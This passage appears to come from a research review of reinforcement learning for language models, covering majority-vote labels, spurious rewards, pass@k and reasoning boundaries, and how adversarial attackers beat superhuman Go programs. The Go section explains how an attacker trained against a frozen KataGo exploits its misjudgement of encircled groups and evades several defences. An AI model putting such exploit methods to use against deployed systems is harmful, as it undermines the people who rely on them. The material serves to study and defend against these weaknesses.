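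Some majority answers would change even without training, because each vote uses new samples. Between two halves of the trained model's samples, 7.3% of wrong majority answers became right, which would be about five of the 66. Training therefore probably repaired around eight problems. Only three of the 68 problems with a right majority answer became wrong, fewer than resampling alone would suggest.

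Across all 500 problems, training on majority labels still mostly improved single samples. It raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from training on true answers. It raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote only from 74.7% to 77.2%, about a quarter of the gain from training on true answers, which raised it to 84.5%. Vote accuracy is the better measure of whether shared errors have gone.

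Individual updates pointing in the wrong direction do not seem to explain this gap. On the hardest problems, doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap at step 10, although the uncertainty range included no difference.

The labels also have to be regenerated as the model changes. At step 20, labels from the base model were nearly as accurate as new ones (33% right compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for new labels. Since fixed labels make training more stable, a developer may have to choose between faster learning and a lower risk of collapse.

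### Training on problems with wrong answers

He and colleagues also found improvement on problems outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH-500 problems, one per run. In every run, the response with the highest reward was wrong most of the time. Even so, after training, the model correctly answered two other problems that it had gotten wrong at temperature zero.

Errors cancelling out across a batch cannot explain this, because each batch contained a single problem. The reward was also trajectory-level entropy, not agreement with a vote. The two test problems were the ones that training on a single problem had already corrected, and the model's most confident responses to them were usually right. Training on any problem may have made the model more confident in general, which would help on these two but could hurt on problems where its most confident response is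 wrong.

In a larger experiment that used majority voting, He et al. selected 32 problems on which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, all the majority labels were still wrong, and more of the samples agreed with them. But accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved, and the model did not collapse. The same training can therefore entrench errors on some questions while improving the answers to others.

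### How much is peculiar to Qwen models

Improvement after training on wrong labels does not prove that the labels contained useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training and rose by these amounts:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
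| Matching the base model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching the majority answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training with majority labels improved the model by only 5.7 points more than training with random rewards, so much of the benefit must have come from behaviour the model already had. Shao and colleagues identified one such behaviour, writing Python code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. Responses with code were right 61% of the time, and the others 28%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to more than 90%.

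Harder questions might get less code, so Shao and colleagues also changed the behaviour directly. They made the untrained Qwen2.5-Math begin every response with a statement that it would use Python, and its accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Many different rewards could strengthen a habit like this in Qwen2.5-Math, because it helps on many questions.

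The gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. Random and incorrect rewards did little for OLMo2 and Llama models or made them worse, and TTRL also failed on most of them. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards not based on the true answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, the limit GRPO places on each update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.8 can gain up to 0.16, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to produce. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the same model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They argue that strong models benefit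 because most of their samples are already right.

Another possible explanation is that the model had memorised the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test with no memorised questions, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards produced stable gains.

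Memorised problems and Qwen's habits don't explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made up of an instruction to solve a maths problem followed by random tokens. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The random tokens contained no problem to learn from, so training must have drawn out an ability the model already had.

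This makes Wilson and colleagues' training results harder to interpret. Their gradient measurements include Llama, but they trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, using majority labels or true answers. Without a run on random rewards, it is unclear how many of the 13 repairs depended on the votes. The wider literature also relies heavily on Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

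### When errors may stop cancelling

Wilson and colleagues report results only up to step 20, but the collapses described in the previous section often took hundreds of steps. Errors that cancel within each batch can still build up if they point in a similar direction across steps. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true updates. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if each step's direction were random.

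If the average stayed at 0.03, the common part of the accumulated error would outweigh the random part after about 34 steps. The true updates are much more consistent, so they could still outweigh the error. But the error may become more consistent as training changes the model. In an extreme case, the model answers 1 to every problem, and every wrong label rewards the same behaviour.

Wilson and colleagues predict that majority labels will work poorly in subjects with widespread misconceptions, where errors on many questions have the same cause. They also expect problems when training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate. The length experiment supports the reasoning behind the first prediction, but its errors came from an artificial rule and it measured only one update. Researchers could test that prediction directly by teaching a model a false formula, then using majority-vote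 training on question sets in which different proportions of the questions depend on the formula. If the prediction is right, training on the other questions should correct the error when few questions depend on the formula, but not when many do.

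## Whether reinforcement learning can reach answers the base model never samples

A correct checker never rewards a wrong answer, which removes the main danger of majority-vote training. But if a model almost never produces the right answer to a question, there is almost nothing to reward, and researchers disagree about whether training can still make progress.

### Fine-tuning on checked samples

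Early methods such as STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) and ReST-EM (Singh et al., 2023) ran several rounds of rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct solutions. ReST-EM starts each round of fine-tuning from the original model to limit overfitting.

Models soon stop improving when trained on their own correct solutions. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the original GSM8K solutions, then trained each on its own correct solutions for several rounds. With only one or two samples per problem, three of the models got worse. With more samples, accuracy rose most in the first round and stopped rising after the third.

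Hard problems were also disappearing from the training data. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that eight samples will contain no correct solution. On MATH, the models' own solutions were shorter than the original ones and covered fewer of the hardest problems. When Ding and colleagues added an original solution for every problem a model had failed, accuracy improved at every sample size they tried. The missing problems probably caused part of the plateau, although the added solutions may also have helped because they were better written.

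Later training rounds may also add little that is new. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained Mistral-7B for five rounds and selected the test problems that a later model solved at temperature zero but the first-round model did not. With up to 64 samples per problem, the first-round model solved nearly all of them. One of the four tests was multiple choice, where 64 guesses would almost always include the right option, but the result also held for mathematics and programming. Both correct and incorrect solutions became less varied over the rounds.

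Reinforcement learning seems to do more than repeat a model's correct solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 62.6% on MATH-500. Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions raised this to 63.4%, and reinforcement learning with a checker raised it to 74.8%. Fine-tuning the base model on solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning gave 74.2%.

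Kim and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produced good solutions that the base model could not produce. The experiment shows that these solutions were better training material, but the base model may already have written similar ones as a small share of its correct solutions.

### Why a group of failures gives no update

As on Question C, a group in which every answer is wrong gives GRPO nothing to learn from, because every reward equals the group's average. The chance that a group contains a success is pass@k, with k equal to the group size:

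| Success rate per sample | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 25% | 90.0% | 99.0% | almost 100% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, only about one group of 16 in 63 contains a right answer. If the rate stays the same, the chance of sampling at least one right answer in 20 passes through the training data is only 27%. A single right answer in a group of 16 has a large effect because its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group is right. In the meantime, updates from other questions can make the right answer more or less likely.

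Kim and colleagues compared success rates before and after training, using 256 samples per problem. The rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training problems that the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, by 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times, and by 0.5 points on those it had never solved.

The trained model failed every attempt at 16.7% of the test problems that the base model had solved one to four times. Kim and colleagues argue that easier problems determine the updates, which can make correct answers to harder problems less likely. Chance could also explain this figure, because a model with an unchanged success rate of 1 in 256 on a problem would fail every attempt in a second batch of 256 about 37% of the time.

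When every answer in a group is wrong, algorithms that score answers by comparing them within the group make no update, but not every algorithm scores answers this way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give each wrong answer a reward of −1 and keep that penalty when the whole group fails. Training then makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and all other answers more likely.

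When the checker rejects an answer, it doesn't identify the right one. If a wrong answer had a probability of 90% and training eliminated it while the others kept their relative shares, a right answer would rise from 0.1% to 1%. In practice the right answer may gain less. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that penalising one option raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so another common wrong answer can gain far more than a rare right one.

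### What sharpening theory proves about coverage

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) give a more precise, theoretical account of how rare answers limit training. They study sharpening, which moves probability towards responses the model already favours. The goal is a model that, on all but a share ε of prompts x, gives the base model's most probable response, y*(x), with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm can only sample responses from the base model and get each one's probability.

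The difficulty depends on the coverage coefficient,

C_cov = average over prompts of 1/π(y*(x) | x),

where π(y*(x) | x) is the probability of the most probable response. Its inverse is the average number of samples needed to see that response once. If the probability is 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.0001 on the rest, the coefficient is (2 + 10,000)/2, or 5,001. The prompts with poor coverage almost entirely determine the result.

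Huang and colleagues prove that, for some families of models, any algorithm with this access needs at least about

C_cov × log|Π| / ε²

samples, leaving out a logarithmic factor. Here |Π| is the number of models the algorithm can choose from. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many sampled responses needs about C_cov × log|Π| / (δε²), again leaving out logarithms. For a fixed δ, this simple method is therefore close to the best possible.

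Online exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage. The algorithm samples from the model as it changes and adds a bonus that encourages it to try responses it knows little about. With such a bonus, Huang and colleagues prove that about

SEC × log|Π| / (γ²δ²ε²)

samples are enough. The number γ measures how far the most probable response is ahead of the next. SEC, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, measures roughly how long new responses can keep providing information that could not be predicted from earlier ones.

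Suppose a response has ten parts with ten options each, and its score is the sum of separate scores for the parts. There are ten billion possible responses but only 100 part scores to learn, so an algorithm could work out the best response without having sampled it. If the responses have no such structure, the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC) can be so large that exploration gains nothing.

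These theorems concern the model's most probable response, which may be wrong. On Question B, sharpening would probably make the common wrong answer more common. Huang and colleagues also tested seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses was more accurate than temperature-zero decoding in 24 of the 42 model-task combinations.

The reward also differs from a checker's. Log-probability gives different responses different scores, so even a poor response can provide information about where to look next, while a checker that only accepts or rejects gives every wrong answer the same score. The theorem shows that exploration can overcome poor coverage under suitable conditions, but the proof does not apply to standard GRPO, which has no exploration bonus.

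### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute about what training does in practice with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a checker on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one sample per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 samples.

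The difference grew during training. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and using 32 samples per question instead of 8 helped only slightly. Raising the sampling temperature to make the trained model's output as varied as the base model's did not restore the lost coverage.

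On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes existing solutions more frequent and that the base model sets an upper bound on what training can achieve.

They also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions, which is lower when the base model gives their tokens higher probability. In a sample of 16 solutions to each of two problems, the solutions looked like ones the base model tends to write. But perplexity is an average over the tokens of one text, while coverage depends on the total probability of all correct texts. A correct solution can therefore have the same perplexity as the base model's usual output even if the base model very rarely produces a correct solution.

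### What many failures can prove

The claim that a base model cannot solve a problem usually rests on a limited number of samples. If none of 256 samples is right, the success rate is probably below 1.2%, because a higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The rate could still be 1%, which is high enough for ordinary training, since about 15% of groups of 16 samples would contain a right answer.

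Sampling settings also affect which answers can appear. The tests by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. This top-p setting discards the least probable tokens, up to about 5% of the total probability at each step, so a solution that needs one of them could never appear. When Yue and colleagues trained models themselves, they used a temperature of 1, which makes rare tokens more likely, so an answer missing from the test samples could still appear in training.

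Lucky guesses can make a model seem more capable than it is. If faulty reasoning reaches the right answer in 0.5% of samples, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 256 samples will be right. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of samples. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. The overall pattern was the same in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

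Guessing matters much more on multiple-choice tests. Yao and colleagues report that a base model reached 100% pass@256 on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options. Ten random guesses among four options would include the right one 94% of the time. At 256 samples, the score mainly shows whether the model still gives every option occasionally.

The results also depend on the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was right, which raised the base model's scores on every test. A stricter rule would have counted some of these responses as failures, so training that only taught the model to present its answers properly could have appeared to teach it to solve new problems. But the looser rule can also reward a response that boxes several guesses.

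### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for falling pass@k that does not assume a fixed upper bound. Raising the success rate p of a problem by a small amount raises its pass@k by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times that amount. For pass@256, this factor is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and practically zero when p is one in eight. Training on a problem that the model already solves once in eight attempts can improve its single-sample accuracy but not its pass@256.

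Such training still concentrates probability on the model's favoured lines of reasoning. Another line that would occasionally solve a different problem can then become too rare to appear. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. In their experiment, pass@256 kept falling after single-sample accuracy had almost stopped rising. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. These are the averages for Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems:

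| | One sample | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Stopping after five epochs would have given up 0.4 percentage points of single-sample accuracy and avoided 4.6 points of the 9.1-point loss in pass@256.

They also trained separate models, each on groups with a single number of right answers out of eight (zero, one, four or eight). Training on groups with no right answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, while training on groups with more right answers could lower it. But training on all-wrong groups can only make wrong answers less likely, and training on all-right groups can only make right answers more likely. The experiment therefore changed the kind of update as well as the choice of problems, and either could explain the result.

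A model can produce an all-fail group on a problem it sometimes solves. With a success rate of 5%, all eight samples are wrong 66% of the time, although at least one of 256 samples would almost certainly be right. The model could probably already solve many of the problems in this experiment occasionally.

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that gives most weight to problems with no successes and ignores those with four or more out of eight. It also reduces the weight of right answers in each update. The pass@256 results were:

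| Test | Base model | Standard training (REINFORCE) | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On the first three tests, the new method mainly prevented a loss. On AIME 2025 it solved 19 problems instead of 16, but this result came from a single training run. The method improved single-sample accuracy on all four tests, though on three of them by less than GRPO did.

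### Two stages and longer training

Yao and colleagues argue that training can first narrow a model's abilities and later widen them. Their analysis considers the choice of a single token. On average, an update changes the score of option v by

η × π(v) × (A(v) − average advantage),

where η is the learning rate, π(v) the option's probability and A(v) its advantage. An option with a small π(v) changes little, however good it is.

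For example, suppose a model can start a problem in three ways. A common start has a probability of 60% and leads to the right answer half the time. A rare start has a probability of 1% and succeeds 90% of the time. The third has a probability of 39% and always fails. The average success rate is 0.309. Each start's score changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its success rate and the average, which is 0.60 × 0.191, or 0.115, for the common start and 0.01 × 0.591, or 0.006, for the rare one. The common start's score rises so much faster that the rare start's probability falls at first, even though the rare start succeeds more often.

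Later, the common start may have a probability of 98% and the other two 1% each. The average success rate is now 0.499, only slightly below the common start's own. The rare start's score now rises about four times as fast as the common one's (in proportion to 0.004 against 0.001), so the rare start begins to catch up. This second stage happens only if the model still samples the rare start after the first stage and that start succeeds more often than the common one. If both always lead to a right answer, a right-or-wrong checker rewards them equally, so training does not shift the model toward the rare one.

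This account fits the argument Liu and colleagues make for long training with their method, ProRL. According to Yao and colleagues, Liu's group argues that earlier studies often stopped after only a few hundred steps and that longer training can reach new kinds of solutions. ProRL periodically resets the optimiser and the reference model. The second reset lets training move further from the original model.

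The decline that Chen and colleagues saw between epochs 5 and 20 does not refute this, because their run had only 140 steps and repeated the same problems without resets. The decline does show that more training is not enough by itself.

Yao and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that only penalises below-average answers. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 14 of 30 problems within 256 samples before training, 14 after ordinary GRPO and 20 after the penalty-only version. Chen and colleagues found that the same model solved 16 problems before training and 14 after GRPO. Only the second study shows a decline, because its score for the base model was two problems higher. Differences of two or three problems on this test are therefore weak evidence for either side.

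### New successes on individual problems

An average can hide gains on some problems if losses on others outnumber them. Chen and colleagues looked for such gains among 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model failed to solve 265 of them in 256 samples each. After two epochs of standard training, the model solved 70 of these 265 at least once. By epoch 20 it solved 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

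Many of the apparent gains may be chance. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.3% has no success in one batch of 256 samples 46% of the time and at least one in the next batch 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how likely it is, if the rate has not changed, that all c successes in two equal batches fall in the second:

(256 choose c) / (512 choose c).

The result is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 70 problems with new successes at epoch 2, 43 had only one new success and three had five or more.

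Even those three cases are not conclusive, because they come from a search through 976 problems. If a problem's success rate is constant, the chance of no successes in one batch and at least five in the next is below 1%. Chance alone could therefore produce up to about nine such cases among the 976 problems if every success rate were near 1%. Most rates were not, so the number expected by chance should be much smaller, but three cases are still too few to rule out chance. A second batch from the base model would have given a direct comparison.

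The evidence for the losses is stronger. By epoch 20, 32 problems had fallen from at least five successes to none, while three had risen from none to at least five. If success rates had stayed constant, the two numbers should have been about equal.

### Mazes the base model never solved

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, found stronger evidence of new successes. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, to give the moves through a maze. The training mazes had paths of at most five steps. The base model solved none of the test mazes with paths of five or more steps in 512 samples, and still none in 1,024:

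| Steps in the path | Base model, 1,024 samples | Trained model, one sample | Trained model, 1,024 samples | Random moves, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 29.9% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 100% | 63% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 41% | 22% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 14% | 6% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.0% | 0% | 2% |

The last column is calculated rather than taken from the study, and it assumes a program that knows the path's length and picks each move at random from the four directions. For five steps there are 4^5, or 1,024, possible sequences, so 1,024 random attempts would include the right one 63% of the time.

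The base model did far worse than random moves, so its failures must come partly from a fault shared across mazes, not only from the number of possible paths. Training may have removed that fault. The trained model made limited gains on longer mazes. On six-step mazes, each of its samples was about 20 times as likely to be right as a random sequence, but with 1,024 samples it solved only about twice as many mazes as 1,024 random sequences did.

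The reward also gave more information than a right-or-wrong checker would. A complete path earned 0.2 points per step, and a wrong path earned 0.1 points for each correct move before its first mistake, both adjusted for turns. Before that adjustment, a correct five-step path earned 1 point, and a path that went wrong after three correct steps earned 0.3. Even if every sample in a group failed, those that got further earned more, so the group could still produce an update.

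Shen and colleagues conclude that training created abilities the base model lacked. Their result is clear evidence that training can make a model solve problems its base model always failed in realistic testing. But the reward gave partial credit for following a known path, so the result does not show that a right-or-wrong checker would have been enough.

### How easier problems help with harder ones

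Performance on six- and seven-step mazes improved although no training maze was that long, so skills learned on short mazes must have carried over. Such transfer can also help with a question whose own groups of sampled answers almost never include a right one.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the problem with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. It solves two-step problems of the same kind 25% of the time, so nearly every group of 16 samples contains a right answer. If training on these easier problems raises the accuracy of each step to 80%, the success rate on the ten-step problem becomes 0.8^10, or about 11%. The share of groups with a right answer to that problem rises from 1.6% to 84%, so the model can now learn from it directly.

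Transfer works this way only if both problems need the same steps. If one step requires a fact the model does not know, practice on the other nine cannot make up for it. Practice on easy problems can also strengthen a habit that fails on harder ones. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this when they fine-tuned models on GSM8K for several rounds, and the gap between the models' performance on the easiest and hardest levels of MATH algebra grew.

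### What each side has established

The evidence that standard training can lower pass@k is strong. Yue and colleagues found this drop across many models and tasks, and Chen and colleagues found it in a separate study. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole drop, given the hand-checked solutions and the programming results. The base model may therefore be the better one to sample from for anyone who can easily check hundreds of answers.

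The maze results contradict the claim that the base model is an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can reach, at least for training with partial credit and easier examples. Chen and colleagues also show why a falling average is weak evidence about individual problems, although their own examples of new successes are uncertain. The case for long training depends on conditions that most of the comparisons did not test, such as resets and many more training steps.

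None of the experiments described here shows that training with a right-or-wrong checker can teach a model to solve a problem it almost never gets right when no easier problems share its steps. On Question C, one sample in a million is right, so only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 samples would contain a correct answer. To learn from that question in practice, the model would first need a higher success rate, through transfer, a better way of exploring, or outside help such as a hint.

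## A flaw that self-play left in Go programs

An error can also survive training with an exact reward if training rarely reaches the situations that would expose it. In the board game Go, programs far stronger than any human lost to a trick that amateurs can see through. Programs from different developers made the same error across board positions of one kind.

### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever holds more of the board wins, after a small bonus is added to White's score. A short program can determine the winner from the final board, so the reward contains no mistakes.

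KataGo, an open-source program, learns only by playing against itself, as Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes. Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, search through possible continuations, using the policy to choose which to explore and the value to judge them. Each continuation added to the search counts as one visit.
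2. Play a move that the search favours, then do the same for the other side with the same network, until the game ends.
3. Train the policy to match the results of the search, and the value to predict the winner.
4. Play new games with the updated network.

By 2022, KataGo's strongest well-tested network had learned from about 57 million games. With more than 128 visits per move, it probably played better than any human.

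### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in this network by training an attacker program to beat it. KataGo's network stayed fixed, and the attacker learned only from its own moves. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own policy to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started from random parameters and played first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and finally against the strongest one with more and more search.

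The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Just before KataGo passed and lost, its value output put its chance of winning above 99.5%. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about passing, then trained a new attacker.

The new attacker found a different weakness. It places a small group of stones that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it with a closed loop of stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo could usually save the loop by capturing the small group inside, but its value output typically shows a winning chance above 99% until shortly before the loop is lost.

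Training this attacker took about one million games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker ranked at about novice level on a public server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. It therefore beat KataGo by exploiting a specific fault.

### More search helped only partly

Search might be expected to correct a bad first impression, since it lets a program look at what happens next. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving KataGo more visits per move, without the added passing rule:

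| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but more search clearly helped overall. However, ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The researchers also studied individual positions from games KataGo had lost. In eight of ten positions where it had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits, it chose a winning move with 500,000. But in five hard positions, all from games it had lost even with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

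Search relies on the same network that misjudges the loop, so it can correct the mistake only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. Attackers trained against programs that searched more learned to make this harder. In their traps, the decisive move came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier attacker.

### Other programs and human players

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs, even though it kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of its opponent's. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

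A human could use the method more flexibly than the attacker did. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The same player also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable. Other people later used the method against several programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

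### Why self-play missed the flaw

Closed loops are rare in ordinary games. Self-play made KataGo even less likely to learn how to attack them, because the same network judged the position for both sides. If the network rates a loop as safe, the side that could capture it has little reason to try, and the side that owns it has little reason to defend it. The game then ends without showing that the loop was in danger.

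The search rule makes this clearer. At each step, KataGo's search explores the move with the highest value of

V + α × P × √N / (1 + n),

where V is the move's estimated value, P is its policy probability, N is roughly the number of visits to the position so far, and n is the number of visits to the move. The constant α controls how much the search explores. Suppose α is 1 and the policy gives the first move of an attack a probability of 0.01%. After 1,500 visits, the most that KataGo used for a move in its later training, the second term is only 0.0001 × √1,500, or about 0.004. If the network values the move even 0.01 below the best alternative, the search won't try it.

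Self-play adds some randomness, so it occasionally produces such moves. But surrounding a large loop takes many moves, so an occasional random one is not enough. The separate attacker avoided this problem because its value output was trained on games in which KataGo lost its loops.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried a simple fix: he began starting about 0.08% of self-play games from positions with loops. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new network using 1,600 visits. The reward had always been accurate, and the network learned from it once training included the right positions. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it then won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

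### Three attempted repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, training new attackers against each:

- **Training on chosen positions.** KataGo's official training continued to include positions with loops, and from February 2024 also positions from the newest attacks.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the defence phases, 18% of games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play.
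- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. The researchers replaced it with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move for the defender | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
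| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Larger loop | 4,096 | 75% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Loop, attacker from the last round | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds | Loop, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Loop, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
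| Transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The first attack in the table uses no loop. It leads KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating board positions then stops KataGo from recapturing.

The defences worked well against attacks that had appeared in training. After KataGo trained on positions from the two attacks on its December 2023 network, the loop attack's success rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the two-stone attack's success rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero. But another attacker then won with a larger loop. This attacker's further training used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the KataGo network it beat, although it built on earlier attackers whose training had used much more than that.

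A human would respond to all these loops in the same way, by capturing the stones inside before losing the loop. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning this general rule.

The defences still made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, so finding attacks with less computing power might make many more rounds practical. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the original beat the ninth-round version in 66% of games.

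### Architecture or missing examples

Wu suggested that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. When the stones form a loop, the information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the group as much safer than it is.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that the loop itself causes the misjudgement. They moved or recoloured one or two stones to open a loop, while leaving the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged. In two such pairs of positions, many versions of KataGo evaluated the open and closed loops very differently. The difference was clearest in a few sets of activations at layer 26 of the network. Training on loops also changed these activations. These findings do not explain how the misjudgement arises.

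The transformer result shows that the flaw does not require convolution, though a transformer could learn the same faulty way of counting. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. However, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the flaw does not require self-play either. They trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players, and it lost 70% of its games against the original attacker when starting from 24 positions that already contained loops.

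Loops are rare in both human games and self-play, so a lack of examples explains the flaw better than self-play alone does. Self-play can produce that lack and sustain it, because the network's own misjudgement helps keep the examples out of its training data.

Architecture can still affect how well a network learns from few examples. A network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers, trained on the same human games, lost only 24% of its games against the attacker. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, and new attackers defeated the other defences.

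Go networks also misjudge rare patterns other than loops. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black survives by letting White capture some stones and then capturing White's stones in return. At one point in the solution, a network trained similarly to KataGo gave White a value of 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. The study also suggests too few training examples as a possible cause.

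### Whether current programs still have the flaw

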